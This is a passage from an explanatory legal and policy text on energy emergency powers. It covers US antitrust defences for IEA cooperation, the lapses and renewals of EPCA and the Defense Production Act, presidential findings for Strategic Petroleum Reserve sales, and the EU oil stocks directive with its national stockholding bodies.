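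The new words do not cover a release of oil that companies hold for themselves and the government does not control. The amendment also left the contract defence unchanged, as the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources expressly stated in its report. That defence still requires an international energy supply emergency, which a stock release alone does not create, so a company that breaks a contract while helping with a stock release cannot rely on section 252 against the customer.

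### Section 708 of the Defense Production Act

The post-1975 version of section 708 resembles section 252 in many ways. Under both, the Attorney General and the FTC supervise the meetings, and companies receive a defence if they follow the rules and act in good faith. The main difference is that section 252 serves one industry and one international programme, while the government can use section 708 in any industry if the President finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence or its preparedness programmes. For section 708, the Attorney General must also find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the purpose.

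Congress kept the two laws separate, making section 252 the only route to an antitrust defence for work on the IEA's emergency programme. In 1982 the Justice Department also concluded that oil companies could use section 708 only for domestic energy purposes, and not to carry out other international commitments such as supplying oil to NATO allies.

In August 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 to set up a voluntary agreement with companies on making and distributing medical supplies, with plans of action for particular kinds of product. The agreement took effect about five months after the President declared a national emergency. The oil companies' agreement, by contrast, had been in place since 1976 in preparation for a future shortage.

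### How a company would join an IEA meeting

The IEA's Industry Advisory Board, a committee of oil companies, planned to meet on 11 September 1998 to discuss a test of coordinated stock releases. Imagine that Bayou Refining, an invented American company outside the voluntary agreement, wanted to take part.

Bayou would first ask the Secretary of Energy for an invitation to join the agreement. If the Secretary considered its participation appropriate, and the Attorney General approved after consulting the FTC, the Secretary would send a written request. Bayou would join by accepting in writing, and the government would publish the request and acceptance in the Federal Register. The agreement sets no deadline for these decisions, so Bayou would have been wise to start early. To protect a sister company under the same majority owner, Bayou would also have to notify the government of the connection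 and explain why the sister company should be included.

Besides joining the agreement, Bayou would need an invitation from the IEA to become a member of the Board, and the Secretary and the Attorney General would have to approve its membership.

The agreement itself had to change before the meeting because it still referred only to oil sharing. The Energy Department proposed amendments on 7 July. The FTC had no objection, and the Justice Department approved them on 27 July, saying that its role had been to ensure that companies could not use the agreement to collude on prices. The government published the required notice on 4 August and planned to adopt the amendments on 24 August, 12 weeks after the new law was signed.

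Participants normally had to give the Energy Department 14 days' notice of a meeting, with the agenda and a list of those expected, so the notice was due by 28 August. If Bayou wanted to bring confidential figures on the types of crude oil its refinery could process, it would need separate written approval from the Secretary, with the Attorney General's agreement. Officials or the IEA would then normally combine its figures with other companies' before anyone else saw them.

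A federal employee would attend the meeting, and the government would keep a record of it. Bayou would have to keep its internal documents about the meeting for five years. If a customer later sued over the discussion of the stock release test, Bayou could use the approvals and the record to support its defence. But if its representative had agreed with a competitor over lunch to hold back petrol in Texas, section 252 would not protect Bayou.

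## 1981 to 2005: emergency powers that expired and were renewed

Sections 251 and 252 belong to EPCA's international title, which had an expiry date in 1997. Congress changed the year to 1999 only on 1 June 1998, in an act that also extended the antitrust defence to stock releases, according to the text from the U.S. Congress. For at least five months, the President could not have ordered oil sharing and companies had no antitrust protection for planning it, though no shortage occurred in that time. If Bayou Refining had wanted to attend an IEA meeting in the spring of 1998 instead of that September, it would have had no antitrust defence.

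Most American energy emergency powers of the 1970s were temporary. Congress let some expire for good and kept renewing others, sometimes late. In 2005 it made the reserve and international powers permanent.

### The powers that Congress let go

The Emergency Petroleum Allocation Act of 1973 authorized the oil price and allocation controls that ended in September 1981. According to notes in the U.S. Code, EPCA set the power to carry out a rationing plan to expire on the same date as the powers in the 1973 act. The President therefore lost his standby authority to ration petrol when the controls ended.

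The President's power to carry out energy-saving plans expired at midnight on 30 June 1985. Two days later, Congress passed an act that confirmed this date in a new section 204 of EPCA and set a later expiry date for the reserve title. The end of the President's power made the dispute over Congress's veto in section 201 irrelevant, since the veto applied to a power that no longer existed. Sections 201 to 203 nevertheless stayed in the law until November 2000. Section 201 still set out a detailed procedure for energy-saving plans, and only section 204 showed that the power to use it had expired.

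### Renewing the reserve

Congress treated the Strategic Petroleum Reserve differently. It moved the expiry date of the reserve title ten times in the 18 years after 1985.

| Date | What happened to the reserve title |
|---|---|
| 2 July 1985 | Congress gives the title its own expiry date |
| 30 June 1989 | Extension |
| 31 March, 10 August and 15 September 1990 | Three extensions in one year |
| October 1994, October 1996, June 1998 | Further extensions |
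| 5 October 1999 | Extension to 31 March 2000 |
| 31 March 2000 | The title expires |
| 9 November 2000 | Congress restores the title until September 2003 |
| 20 February 2003 | Extension to 30 September 2008 |
| 8 August 2005 | Congress repeals the expiry date |

The second extension of 1990 became law eight days after Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August. The third, in September, also added a limited power to release oil from the reserve in smaller domestic shortages. *The Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (Congressional Research Service, 2017) traces this power to the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill in Alaska. Congress did not change the expiry date again for four years.

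In the same crisis, however, Congress let the Defense Production Act lapse, although Iraq's invasion of Kuwait had made the need for that law obvious too. Most of the act's powers were out of force from October 1990 to August 1991, including throughout the war to expel Iraq. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists this as one of at least two lapses in the past 40 years.

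### The lapse of 2000

The reserve's authority expired on 31 March 2000, when oil was expensive and world consumption exceeded production. That day, Clinton (2000), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, called the option to use the reserve "an essential line of defense" and blamed the House of Representatives for failing to extend it. His administration had been pressing oil-producing countries to pump more and had won commitments from them. It had also strongly resisted calls to release oil from the reserve, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Coping with High Oil Prices*.

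On 12 April the House passed a bill that also provided for a reserve of home heating oil. The Senate took until October, delayed by a dispute that had little to do with whether the President should be able to release oil in an emergency. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Government* (2000) reported that Senator Barbara Boxer held up the bill until Senator Frank Murkowski dropped an amendment on how oil companies pay for drilling on federal land. Murkowski wanted to continue a pilot programme that let the government take its share in oil instead of cash.

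In early July the Energy Department's general counsel determined that the administration still had authority to set up an interim heating oil reserve in the Northeast, which soon held 2 million barrels. In September the government announced a swap of 30 million barrels from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, and it finished awarding the oil on 24 October. The winning bidders promised to return 31.36 million barrels in 2001, about 4.5 percent more than they took, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001).

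The government moved 30 million barrels out of the reserve at a time when the law governing the reserve had expired. The research service wrote that the "explicit" authorities had lapsed, which does not rule out an implied one. The best argument for implied authority was probably that Congress kept appropriating money to operate the reserve and presumably expected operations to continue. That could perhaps justify a loan of oil to willing companies, but an emergency sale would have been harder to defend, because the section setting the conditions for one had expired with the rest of the title. Even the swap led to a House subcommittee hearing on 19 October, with witnesses from a refining company and the New York Mercantile Exchange (House Committee on Commerce, *Strategic Petroleum Reserve*, 2000).

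Public Law 106-469 restored the authority on 9 November, after a lapse of more than seven months. It also made the heating oil reserve permanent and simplified the rules for selling oil from the main reserve. Previously, the government could generally release oil only under a distribution plan prepared in advance, and could set prices and allocate the oil by rule. The amendment notes in OpenJurist's *Drawdown and sale of petroleum products* show that the new law replaced the plan and the pricing and allocation rules with public sale to the highest qualified bidder.

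The new law also contained a mistake. It renewed the power to operate the reserve through fiscal year 2003, but one section still authorised funding only until 31 March 2000, which had already passed. A speaker in the House explained the error in March 2001 (Congressional Record, 2001). The reserve cost about $165 million a year to run and kept running because a separate appropriations act had already provided the money for that year.

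### What stops when a law lapses

A lapse has little immediate effect on property the government already owns. In 2000 the reserve's 571 million barrels remained in caverns in Texas and Louisiana, and nobody suggested the government had lost title to them.

Funds can also remain available after the power to spend them expires, because Congress often sets the two expiry dates in different laws. For example, in July 2025 Congress provided $1 billion for purchases under the Defense Production Act, available until 30 September 2027. Under the law as it stood after September 2026, the purchasing powers would end on 11 December 2026, more than nine months earlier.

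Existing contracts may continue after a law lapses, depending on how Congress wrote the expiry clause. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can give a contract a priority rating, which obliges the supplier to fill it ahead of other customers' orders. When the act lapsed in October 2025, agencies could not award new rated contracts or add ratings to existing unrated ones. But the act's expiry clause protects the "carrying out" of contracts already in place. *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, from the law firm Haynes Boone, suggested that agencies could arguably even place new rated orders under framework contracts that already had a rating.

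The two laws differ most in their effect on companies that cooperate with the government. Congress exempted four sections of the Defense Production Act from its expiry date, including section 707, which shields companies from liability when they comply with the act, and section 708, which covers voluntary agreements and antitrust protection. The pandemic agreement on medical supplies could therefore have kept its antitrust protection through a lapse. EPCA's section 252 had no such exemption after 1985, and oil companies could not use section 708 for IEA work instead. A company would probably have kept its defence for meetings held before the expiry, as it does when the Attorney General revokes an approval, but its lawyers would have advised it not to attend later ones.

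A government can therefore improvise ways to use its own oil when its emergency powers lapse, as the Energy Department did in 2000, but it cannot easily order a private company to act or promise the company a defence in court that no current statute provides.

### What became permanent in 2005

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 ended these renewals. Its section 301, headed "Permanent Authority to Operate the Strategic Petroleum Reserve and Other Energy Programs", repealed the expiry dates of the reserve title and the international title three years before they would have taken effect. The power to order oil sharing and the antitrust defence therefore no longer expire.

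The time limits that remain in EPCA apply to each use of a power, such as the 90-day and 12-month limits on oil sharing. A release under the limited power that Congress added in 1990 must end within 60 days. After a limit runs out, the President can generally use the power again when the legal conditions are met, without a new act of Congress.

### The Defense Production Act since 2025

Congress never made the Defense Production Act permanent in the same way. The act has had an expiry date since 1950, and by February 2026 Congress had renewed its provisions at least 53 times, or about once every 17 months. Two recent renewals lasted five and six years, and the second expired on 30 September 2025.

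Congress missed that deadline. In November 2025 it extended the act to 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), and in December the annual defence bill extended the act to 30 September 2026. On 2 September 2026 the President signed a stopgap spending law that extended it by ten weeks, to 11 December (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). The bill had started as a measure on duty-free trade with African countries. The text on GovInfo covers the Defense Production Act in one sentence, between food aid and fees for regulating toxic chemicals.

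Congress was also considering a longer renewal. The Defense Production Act Modernization Act of 2026 would extend the powers by five years and attach new conditions, according to a summary by the Congressional Research Service (2026).

### Whether emergency powers should expire

Expiry dates became more useful to Congress after the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in 1983. Congress can pass an act to take a power back, but the President can veto it, and he has an obvious reason to do so when the power is his own. If the power has an expiry date, Congress can end it by not renewing it.

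Congress has sometimes used this advantage. At the first renewal of the Defense Production Act in 1953, it let four of the act's seven titles expire, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The government lost its powers under the act to requisition property, fix prices and wages, settle labour disputes and control consumer credit. Renewals also give legislators an occasion to repair a law. The 1998 renewal of EPCA closed the gap in the antitrust defence, which might have taken much longer without a deadline.

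But repeated renewal has done little to keep the Defense Production Act narrow. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. Energy spending in 2026 supports his argument. By June the Energy Department had set aside up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants and up to $75 million for a coal export terminal, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). Congress renewed the act in September without adding a condition, and in October the department announced another $42 million for a gas pipeline that New York officials had opposed. The Congressional Research Service notes that short extensions can give members time to work out substantive changes. But they can also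 become routine and postpone the review that the expiry date was supposed to force.

The main argument for making emergency powers permanent is that an emergency may arrive while they have lapsed. Legislators can reply that a crisis prompts them to act, as it did with the extension of August 1990, but the crisis did not stop the Defense Production Act from lapsing two months later. Expiry dates also give leverage to people with other goals, as in the Senate's dispute over oil payments in 2000.

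Gaps in legal authority are more serious when a country has made an international commitment, because the commitment continues when the power lapses. In the summer of 2000 the United States still owed the other IEA members everything it had promised in 1974. The risk that some country lacks authority also grows with the number of countries. The lapse of 2000 covered about 3 percent of the twenty years from 1985 to 2005. If twenty countries each lacked authority 3 percent of the time, and the gaps fell at random, the chance that at least one lacked it on any given day would be 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46 percent. This may be tolerable for an oil release, since the other members can sell more. Such a gap would be much worse for an agreement that fails if a single important member cannot act.

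An expiry date makes the most sense for a power that officials use constantly, as they now use the Defense Production Act's subsidies, because legislators then have recent decisions to review. A standby power may go unused for years, which leaves legislators little to review, and a lapse may go unnoticed until a government needs the power. The arrangement that EPCA reached in 2005 seems better for standby powers, since it makes the power permanent but sets a deadline for each use.

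## 1991 to 2022: the President's power to release oil from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve

Congress made the authority permanent in 2005, but under section 161 of EPCA, the Secretary of Energy can still hold an emergency sale of oil from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve only after the President has made a finding. Between 1991 and 2022, Presidents made five findings that led to sales, each in connection with a collective action, the IEA's term for a joint release of oil stocks by its members.

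### Which finding allows which sale

Section 161, which OpenJurist reproduces from the U.S. Code with a record of its amendments, works as a series of questions:

1. Does a "severe energy supply interruption" require a sale? If the President finds that it does, the Secretary may sell any amount.
2. Do American obligations under the IEP Agreement require a sale? If the President finds that they do, the Secretary may again sell any amount.
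3. Is there some lesser shortage? The President can then allow a limited sale of up to 30 million barrels over no more than 60 days.
4. Has the President made no finding at all? The Secretary can still sell or lend up to 5 million barrels to test the system, and can lend oil under a separate section of the act. Any other sale needs a new act of Congress.

An interruption can count as severe in two ways. The older definition, in section 3(8) of EPCA, requires a national energy shortage. The President must determine that the shortage is, or is likely to be, an emergency of significant scope and duration, and that it "may cause major adverse impact" on national safety or the economy. As the IEA sets out, the shortage must also result, or be likely to result, from an interruption in imported or domestic oil supplies, or from sabotage, terrorism or an act of God.

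Congress added a price test in 1992. It requires an emergency with a significant reduction in supply, a severe price increase already caused by the emergency, and a likelihood that the increase will do major harm to the economy. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress had deliberately left prices out of the original law because it was unclear what price should trigger a sale, and a known threshold might have changed how oil companies managed their own stocks. This omission became a problem in the Gulf crisis of 1990. Prices were no longer controlled and buyers could bid freely for scarce oil, so the shortage appeared as higher prices, and the administration would not sell oil simply to bring prices down.

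For the limited sale, the President must find that there is, or is likely to be, a domestic or international shortage of significant scope or duration, and that a sale would help directly and significantly. The Secretary of Energy must find that the sale will not impair the country's ability to meet its obligations under the IEP Agreement, and the Secretary of Defense must find that it will not impair national security. The sale also cannot leave the reserve with less than 252.4 million barrels.

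Summaries of these limits are often wrong. The Department of Energy's *Statutory Authority for an SPR Drawdown* omits the findings by the two Secretaries. The IEA gives 340 million barrels as both the minimum stock and the maximum sale, although the maximum has always been 30 million. The minimum is harder to track because Congress has lowered it four times, from 500 million barrels to 450 million in 2016, to 350 million and then 340 million in 2018, and to 252.4 million in 2021. Each of the four acts also ordered sales from the reserve, so Congress apparently lowered the minimum to allow for those sales.

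Even the current minimum may be too high for the President to keep using the limited power. The reserve held about 413 million barrels in December 2025, according to GAO's *Energy Security* (2026). Releasing the 172 million barrels that the United States promised in March 2026 would take the reserve below the minimum until companies returned some oil.

### From the finding to the first delivery

A finding normally leaves the amount and rate of sale to the Secretary. The Energy Department then publishes a notice of sale listing how much oil of each type it is offering, where the oil is, when companies can collect it and how to bid. Companies submit bids, and the department awards contracts to the highest qualified bidders. It can cancel all or part of the offer. Operators deliver the oil by pumping water into the underground salt caverns, which pushes the oil out to pipelines and tankers.

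EPCA sets no deadline for releasing oil. The often-quoted 13 days comes from the Department of Energy's own performance criteria, which, according to GAO, require oil to begin flowing within 13 days of the President's decision and to reach the maximum rate within 15.

The first two emergency sales took longer than 13 days to deliver any oil, according to the Department of Energy's *History of SPR Releases*. In 1991 the department issued its notice of sale less than 12 hours after the President's authorisation on 16 January. Companies submitted bids on 28 January, the department chose among them two days later, and the first oil left on 5 February, 20 days after the authorisation. In 2005 the department gave companies only three days to bid online. But it announced the winners on 14 September and delivered the first oil on 26 September, 24 days after the President's finding. The 13-day figure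 is therefore better evidence of what the reserve's equipment should be able to do than of how long a sale takes.

Section 161 lets the government sell its oil but not force anyone to buy it, so a sale can also fall short of the amount offered. In 1991 the department offered 33.75 million barrels, the American share of the IEA's plan, and sold 17.3 million. Bids for high-sulphur crude were low, and Energy Secretary James Watkins accepted only offers above 97.5 percent of the benchmark price. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the department sold 10.8 million of the 15 million barrels of low-sulphur crude it offered, but only 200,000 of the 15 million barrels of high-sulphur crude. The storm had shut refineries, so the main shortage was of petrol and other refined products, which crude oil could do little to relieve.

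### Selling oil and lending it

The government can also release oil through an exchange, as it did in 2000. Companies borrow the oil and later return it with extra oil as a premium.

The legal basis for an exchange is section 160, which the U.S. Code places among the rules on filling the reserve. It lets the Secretary "acquire, place in storage, transport, or exchange" oil. The Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Petroleum Reserve Oil Releases* (2022) explains that the government needs the premium because it has to acquire oil through the transaction. An exchange requires no finding by the President, and the reserve gets its oil back if the borrower performs the contract. After an emergency sale, the government can use the proceeds to buy replacement oil, but no law requires it to do so.

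The government can ask for a larger premium when oil for immediate delivery costs much more than oil for later delivery, because a borrower then gains by taking oil now. The premium was 3 to 8 percent in November 2021 and 18 to 22 percent in March 2026, according to Employ America's *A Quick Reaction to the SPR Exchange*.

Small exchanges can be quick because the department negotiates them with refineries that have asked for help. After Katrina made landfall in Louisiana on 29 August 2005, the first loan reached a refiner on 3 September, more than three weeks before the first delivery from the emergency sale. In June 2000, when a collapsed dry dock blocked a shipping channel in Louisiana, oil began to flow three days after the department's first agreement with a refinery.

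Larger exchanges are harder to justify legally. The IEA's account of EPCA says that section 161 alone governs the release and distribution of the reserve's oil and that the act prohibits releases for other purposes. A critic could argue that a loan meant to calm the market is a release without the required finding. The government can answer that a loan is a way of acquiring oil, and that section 161(a) restricts only the power to "drawdown and sell". The clause said "drawdown and distribute", which would more naturally include a loan, until Congress changed it in November 2000, weeks after the Clinton administration's exchange of 30 million barrels. The government's answer is persuasive for a loan to a refinery cut off from its supply, but less so for an exchange like the one in March 2026, through which the Department of Energy planned to provide the whole American share of a collective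 action.

### What each President cited

The treaty was certainly the sole legal basis for a sale once, on 1 March 2022.

| Finding | Legal ground | Barrels offered | Barrels sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 January 1991, Gulf War | Severe interruption, section 3(8) | 33.75 million | 17.3 million |
| 2 September 2005, Hurricane Katrina | Severe interruption, price test | 30 million | 11.0 million |
| June 2011, war in Libya | Probably severe interruption | 30 million | 30.6 million |
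| 1 March 2022, war in Ukraine | Treaty obligations | 30 million | 30.3 million |
| 31 March 2022, war in Ukraine | Severe interruption, section 3(8) | Up to 160 million planned | About 150 million |

The last figure is the department's total of 180 million barrels for both 2022 sales, minus the first sale.

In 1991 President George H. W. Bush acted before any shortage had occurred. His press secretary, Fitzwater (1991), announced a finding that events in the Persian Gulf had produced a "potential" national shortage amounting to a severe interruption. Fitzwater called the release a precaution in line with the IEA's plan of 11 January, under which the United States was to supply 1.125 million of the 2.5 million barrels a day. But Bush did not rely on the treaty. Fitzwater did not say why, though one reason may have been the Justice Department's doubts in 1982 about whether a Governing Board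 decision could create an "obligation".

Oil prices fell by nearly $10 a barrel the next day. The Energy Department credits the swift release for much of the calm in the market. The Congressional Research Service reports that analysts attributed the fall to news that allied forces were crippling Iraq's air power, and that some people criticised the release as unnecessary. Since the IEA had activated its plan the same day, the fall in price alone cannot show how much the US release calmed the market.

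In 2005 President George W. Bush used the price test. Bush (2005), in *Memorandum on Finding of a Severe Energy Supply Interruption*, wrote that the price increase "is likely to or may cause" major harm to the economy, although the statute requires that it be "likely to cause" it. He added that the sale would allow the United States to meet its obligations under the IEP Agreement, but he did not make this a ground for the finding. The finding cites section 161(d), so the Congressional Research Service was mistaken when it wrote, in one passage of its 2012 report, that he had used the limited power.

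Accounts differ on which finding supported the 2011 sale. The same report's summary says that President Obama ordered the sale to satisfy treaty obligations, but the report's table of releases lists a finding of a severe interruption, as does the Department of Energy's *SPR Drawdowns (IEA Collective Actions)*. The department's list is the better evidence because the department ran the sale, but the list treats the two findings of 2022 as one and leaves out the treaty.

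In the first finding of 2022, *Finding that a Drawdown and Sale of Petroleum*, Biden (2022) determined that American obligations under the IEP Agreement required a sale. He described energy shortages and rising prices but did not find a severe interruption. The acting director of the White House budget office, Young (2022), understood the decision in the same way, writing in *Budgetary Impact Analysis for Presidential Memorandum* that the release followed the IEA's "coordinated call" to its 31 members.

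Thirty days later Biden relied on the other ground, a "national energy supply shortage" caused, or likely to be caused, by an interruption in imported petroleum products. The White House's *Finding of a Severe Energy Supply Interruption* (2022) mentions the IEA's decision of 1 March only as background. The United States had been a net exporter of petroleum in 2021, so Biden had to read that phrase broadly, although a net exporter can still suffer when some imports stop. On 7 April the Energy Secretary presented the sale as part of a further release with other IEA members.

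### Permission without a duty

The treaty ground lets a country with enough oil help others without having to find that there is an emergency at home. This has become more useful to the United States as its production has grown. As a net exporter, it no longer has to hold stocks equal to 90 days of imports, but its share of a collective action is still just over 40 percent, according to GAO.

Section 161 does not oblige the President to follow an IEA decision. It forbids a sale "unless" he has made a finding, but it never requires him to make one. If Biden had refused in March 2022, other members might have accused the United States of breaking its commitment, but he would not have violated section 161. His finding also allowed the Secretary to cancel the sale if she decided that circumstances no longer supported it, which suggests that he did not treat the sale as an obligation.

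The executive branch had also helped to create the obligation. Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm chaired the IEA meeting on 1 March that agreed on the release, and on the same day Biden directed her to sell the oil. His finding assumed that the Board's decision created an obligation, which the Justice Department had considered debatable in 1982. The finding did not name the treaty article that made the decision binding. A later President could cite the finding as precedent, but no court has endorsed it.

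The law permits the President to release oil but does not require it, and so far that has been enough. Presidents of both parties joined every collective action from 1991 to 2022. But they appear to have wanted these releases, and none had to decide whether to carry out an IEA decision he opposed. The record therefore gives other IEA members little evidence of how far they could rely on American law under a reluctant President.

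### Who can check a finding

Critics can argue that nobody can effectively review the President's finding. The statutory test is what "the President determines", and words such as "significant" and "major" give him wide discretion. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a case about the closure of a naval shipyard, the Supreme Court held that courts cannot review how a President exercises discretion that a statute commits to him. A court might still intervene if he ignored the statutory grounds altogether.

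Someone would also have to sue. An oil producer could claim that a release had lowered the price of its oil, but it would have to show that the release caused its loss, and much of the oil might have left the reserve before a court ruled. No court seems to have reviewed any of the five findings.

Congress controls the money and has set limits on sales, as defenders of the law can point out, but its control over money mostly affects what happens after a release. An emergency sale brings in revenue, as Young (2022) noted of the second sale that year in *Budgetary Impact Analysis for Presidential Finding*, so the President does not need money from Congress to release oil, though he does need it to replace the oil. When President Trump ordered officials to fill the reserve at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, Congress did not approve the purchase, according to the Council on Foreign Relations'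 *How Does the U.S. Government Use the Strategic Petroleum Reserve*. After the 2022 sales, Congress took back $10.4 billion of the proceeds, which could have bought replacement oil, but it also kept 140 million barrels in the reserve by cancelling sales it had planned.

The statutory limits are a weaker check. The caps of 30 million barrels and 60 days apply only to the limited sale, and a President can avoid them by making one of the two main findings, as Presidents did in 2005 and 2022. The Secretary must normally give Congress 14 days' notice of a test sale of up to 5 million barrels and must report monthly during a limited sale, but Section 161 requires neither for an unlimited sale.

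Congress has more influence over how much oil a President has available. Between 2015 and April 2022, it passed eight laws requiring sales of up to 358.6 million barrels by 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service, although it later cancelled some of those sales. That is about twice as much as Biden released under his two findings. Congress could also cap emergency sales by law, subject to the President's veto.

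The objection is therefore largely correct about any single release, because once the President has made a finding, neither Congress nor a court is likely to stop the sale in time. This lack of a check is easier to accept because the government owns the oil and the finding requires nothing of private companies. An order under section 251 would take oil from private companies, which would have a strong reason to sue and an obvious loss to show a court. So the absence of lawsuits over the reserve is poor evidence that a court would uphold a loosely worded finding if a President used it to give orders to private companies.

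## 2009 onward: the EU oil stocks directive and the national laws under it

From 1968, European law required member states to keep a minimum stock of oil, equal at first to 65 days of consumption and later to 90. A 1973 directive also required them to give their authorities the power to release stocks and restrict consumption in a shortage.

The EU replaced these rules with the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2009/119/EC* (2009). According to *Final act* (2009), the European Parliament's summary of the new law, one aim was to bring EU rules into line with IEA-led stock releases. A directive binds member states to a result but leaves them to write the national laws that achieve it. Permission to sell oil from a cavern in northern Germany therefore comes from a German act, which EU law requires Germany to have.

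### What member states must hold

Each member state must ensure that oil stocks equal to 90 days of net imports or 61 days of consumption, whichever is larger, are held for its benefit at all times. The consumption figure can be larger for countries that produce some of their own oil. For example, a country that consumes 200,000 barrels a day and imports half of them needs 12.2 million barrels to cover 61 days of consumption, but only 9 million to cover 90 days of net imports, so the higher figure applies. Governments cannot count military stocks or oil in pipelines and service stations. They must also deduct 10 percent from what they count, so a country needs about 100 days of oil to be credited with 90.

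A government can hold the oil itself, set up a public body to do so, or require companies to. A company with this duty has the right to delegate at least 30 percent of it, for example to the public body or to another company with surplus oil. The oil may also be stored in another member state. The host state may not hinder its transfer or release once there is reason to use the emergency procedures, so that countries can rely on oil they store abroad in a crisis.

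The oil must be available and physically accessible at all times, even when it shares a tank with a company's ordinary stock, but the government does not have to own it. Oil seized by a creditor or belonging to a bankrupt company does not count. A government can also keep "specific stocks", which are refined products such as diesel or jet fuel. The state or its stockholding body must own these stocks, and the state must make them immune from creditors. A country with less than 30 days of specific stocks must hold at least a third of its whole obligation as refined products.

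Article 20 of the directive requires every member state to have procedures in place that let its authorities release stocks quickly and restrict consumption in a major disruption. If a country let the law behind these procedures lapse, the European Commission, the EU's executive, could take it to the EU's Court of Justice. Other IEA members had no practical way to make Congress renew the American reserve law when it expired in 2000.

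### Who may release oil, and when the Commission has a say

The rest of Article 20 depends on whether there is an "effective international decision to release stocks". The directive defines this as "any decision in force taken by the Governing Board of the International Energy Agency" to put oil on the market by releasing members' stocks, taking additional measures, or both.

Once the Board has made such a decision, a member state with obligations under it may use its emergency stocks at once. The state doesn't need the Commission's permission but must notify the Commission immediately. The Commission can then consult the Coordination Group, a committee of member states' representatives, about the effect of the release.

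The article provides only that these states "may" use their stocks. The Council of the European Union wrote in the preamble that member states should release oil to the extent the IEA decision provides, but a preamble does not create duties by itself. Any duty to release the oil therefore has to come from the IEP Agreement.

This is a problem for EU members outside the IEA, of which there were eight in 2009. That year, the European Parliament asked that the Commission involve them on an equal footing, according to Parltrack, a database of the Parliament's work. Malta, for example, is not an IEA member and so has no obligations under a Governing Board decision. The clause about fulfilling such obligations therefore appears to give it no authority. Instead, the Commission should consult the Coordination Group and then recommend a release to member states, and Malta can follow or decline that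 recommendation. Malta has a seat in the Coordination Group but no vote on the Governing Board, whose decision starts the process.

Without an IEA decision, the procedure is slower. If a member state with supply difficulties asks for a consultation, the Commission must normally arrange one within four days. It then determines whether there has been a "major supply disruption", meaning a substantial and sudden drop in supply to the EU or a member state. If so, it authorises the release of stocks that governments have offered, but it cannot make them offer more. *Who controls Europe’s emergency oil* (Euronews, 2026) describes the Commission as a "switchboard" between national leaders, who control the stocks, and the IEA, which coordinates the volumes.

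In an especially urgent case or a local crisis, a government can release the stocks it immediately needs and inform the Commission at once. The directive's preamble excludes price movements from these cases. Germany released stocks in 2018 without an IEA decision, when the Rhine was low. The trade site Oil & Gas Advancement reported that Hungary and Slovakia used part of their stocks after a disruption to the Druzhba pipeline. After a release under any of these procedures, the Commission sets a reasonable time for the country to refill its stocks.

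### A reference that moves with the IEA

The words "any decision in force" cover decisions that the Governing Board makes after 2009, including decisions on grounds that nobody foresaw then. The directive sets no 7 percent threshold and does not require Europe itself to be short of oil. The American argument of 1982 over whether emergency powers applied in smaller disruptions would therefore be hard to repeat under the directive.

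The Commission, working with a committee of national officials, can also clarify or amend the directive's definitions, including this one, without a new directive from the Council. It has a similar power over the methods for calculating stocks, which it used to adopt *Commission Implementing Directive (EU) 2018/1581* (2018).

EU law normally forbids a country to let its stocks fall below the minimum. The Board's decision temporarily lifts that restriction and takes nothing from a private company. The usual objection to a moving reference, that foreign governments help to decide what the law requires, therefore has less force here than it would against a law like section 251 of EPCA.

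Germany wrote the same moving reference into its stock law, the Bundestag's *Gesetz über die Bevorratung mit Erdöl und Erdölerzeugnissen* (2012). Section 12 allows a release to fulfil duties arising from a Governing Board decision, or in solidarity with other members of the IEA or the EU. The second ground could be useful if someone argued that the Board's decision was not binding, because Germany could still lawfully release oil to help other members.

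### The central stockholding entity

A central stockholding entity is a body that a member state sets up to buy, keep and sell emergency oil stocks. Each member state can have only one. The entity must work in the general interest and not for profit, but the directive does not prescribe its legal form.

Germany's entity, the Erdölbevorratungsverband (EBV), is a public-law corporation. From 1966, German law required refiners and importers to hold stocks without payment. This raised constitutional doubts, according to EBV's *Mineralölpflichtbevorratung in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2026), and in 1978 a new law created EBV to take over much of the task. EBV has been responsible for the whole German obligation since 1998. Because EBV already existed, the directive required little new administration. In the Bundesrat's *Drucksache 463/11* (2011), the government estimated the extra reporting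 costs for the authorities at €4,800 a year.

Any business that imports or produces at least 25 tonnes a year of petrol, diesel, heating oil or jet fuel for the German market must belong to EBV. Members pay a levy of €3.56 a tonne, or about 0.3 cents a litre, and pass it on to their customers. The levy covers running costs of around €300 million a year, mainly for storage and borrowing.

EBV bought its oil largely with loans. At the end of 2025 it owed about €2.1 billion and held stocks equivalent to 19.7 million tonnes of crude. It therefore owed about €107 a tonne, or roughly €15 a barrel, which is far less than the oil is worth. The government does not guarantee the loans, but lenders have other protection. EBV cannot enter insolvency proceedings, and only an act of parliament can dissolve it, in which case the federal government would take over any remaining debts.

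Austria's *Erdölbevorratungsgesetz 2012*, published in the government's legal database, RIS, places the stock duty on importers. Austria gives lenders to its central stockholding entity, a company called ELG, more explicit support through a federal guarantee, according to notes on the bill from WKO, the Austrian chamber of commerce.

Without protection from creditors, a court order could tie up the oil during a crisis. The 2017 version of the German act exempts EBV's specific stocks from seizure, but it does not give EBV's other oil the usual protection for property that a public body needs for its work. Oil that Germany stores for another EU country is immune when that country needs it for a release under Article 20.

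Other governments divide the work between public bodies and companies differently. In France, companies that supply fuel must hold oil stocks, but they pass much of this duty to an industry committee, the CPSSP, which pays a separate company, SAGESS, to own and store the oil. The Netherlands uses a foundation, COVA, and Ireland uses a state-owned company, the National Oil Reserves Agency (NORA). The United Kingdom, which left the EU in 2020 but remains in the IEA, has no such body.

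| Country | Who holds the emergency oil | Who pays | Who decides on a release |
|---|---|---|---|
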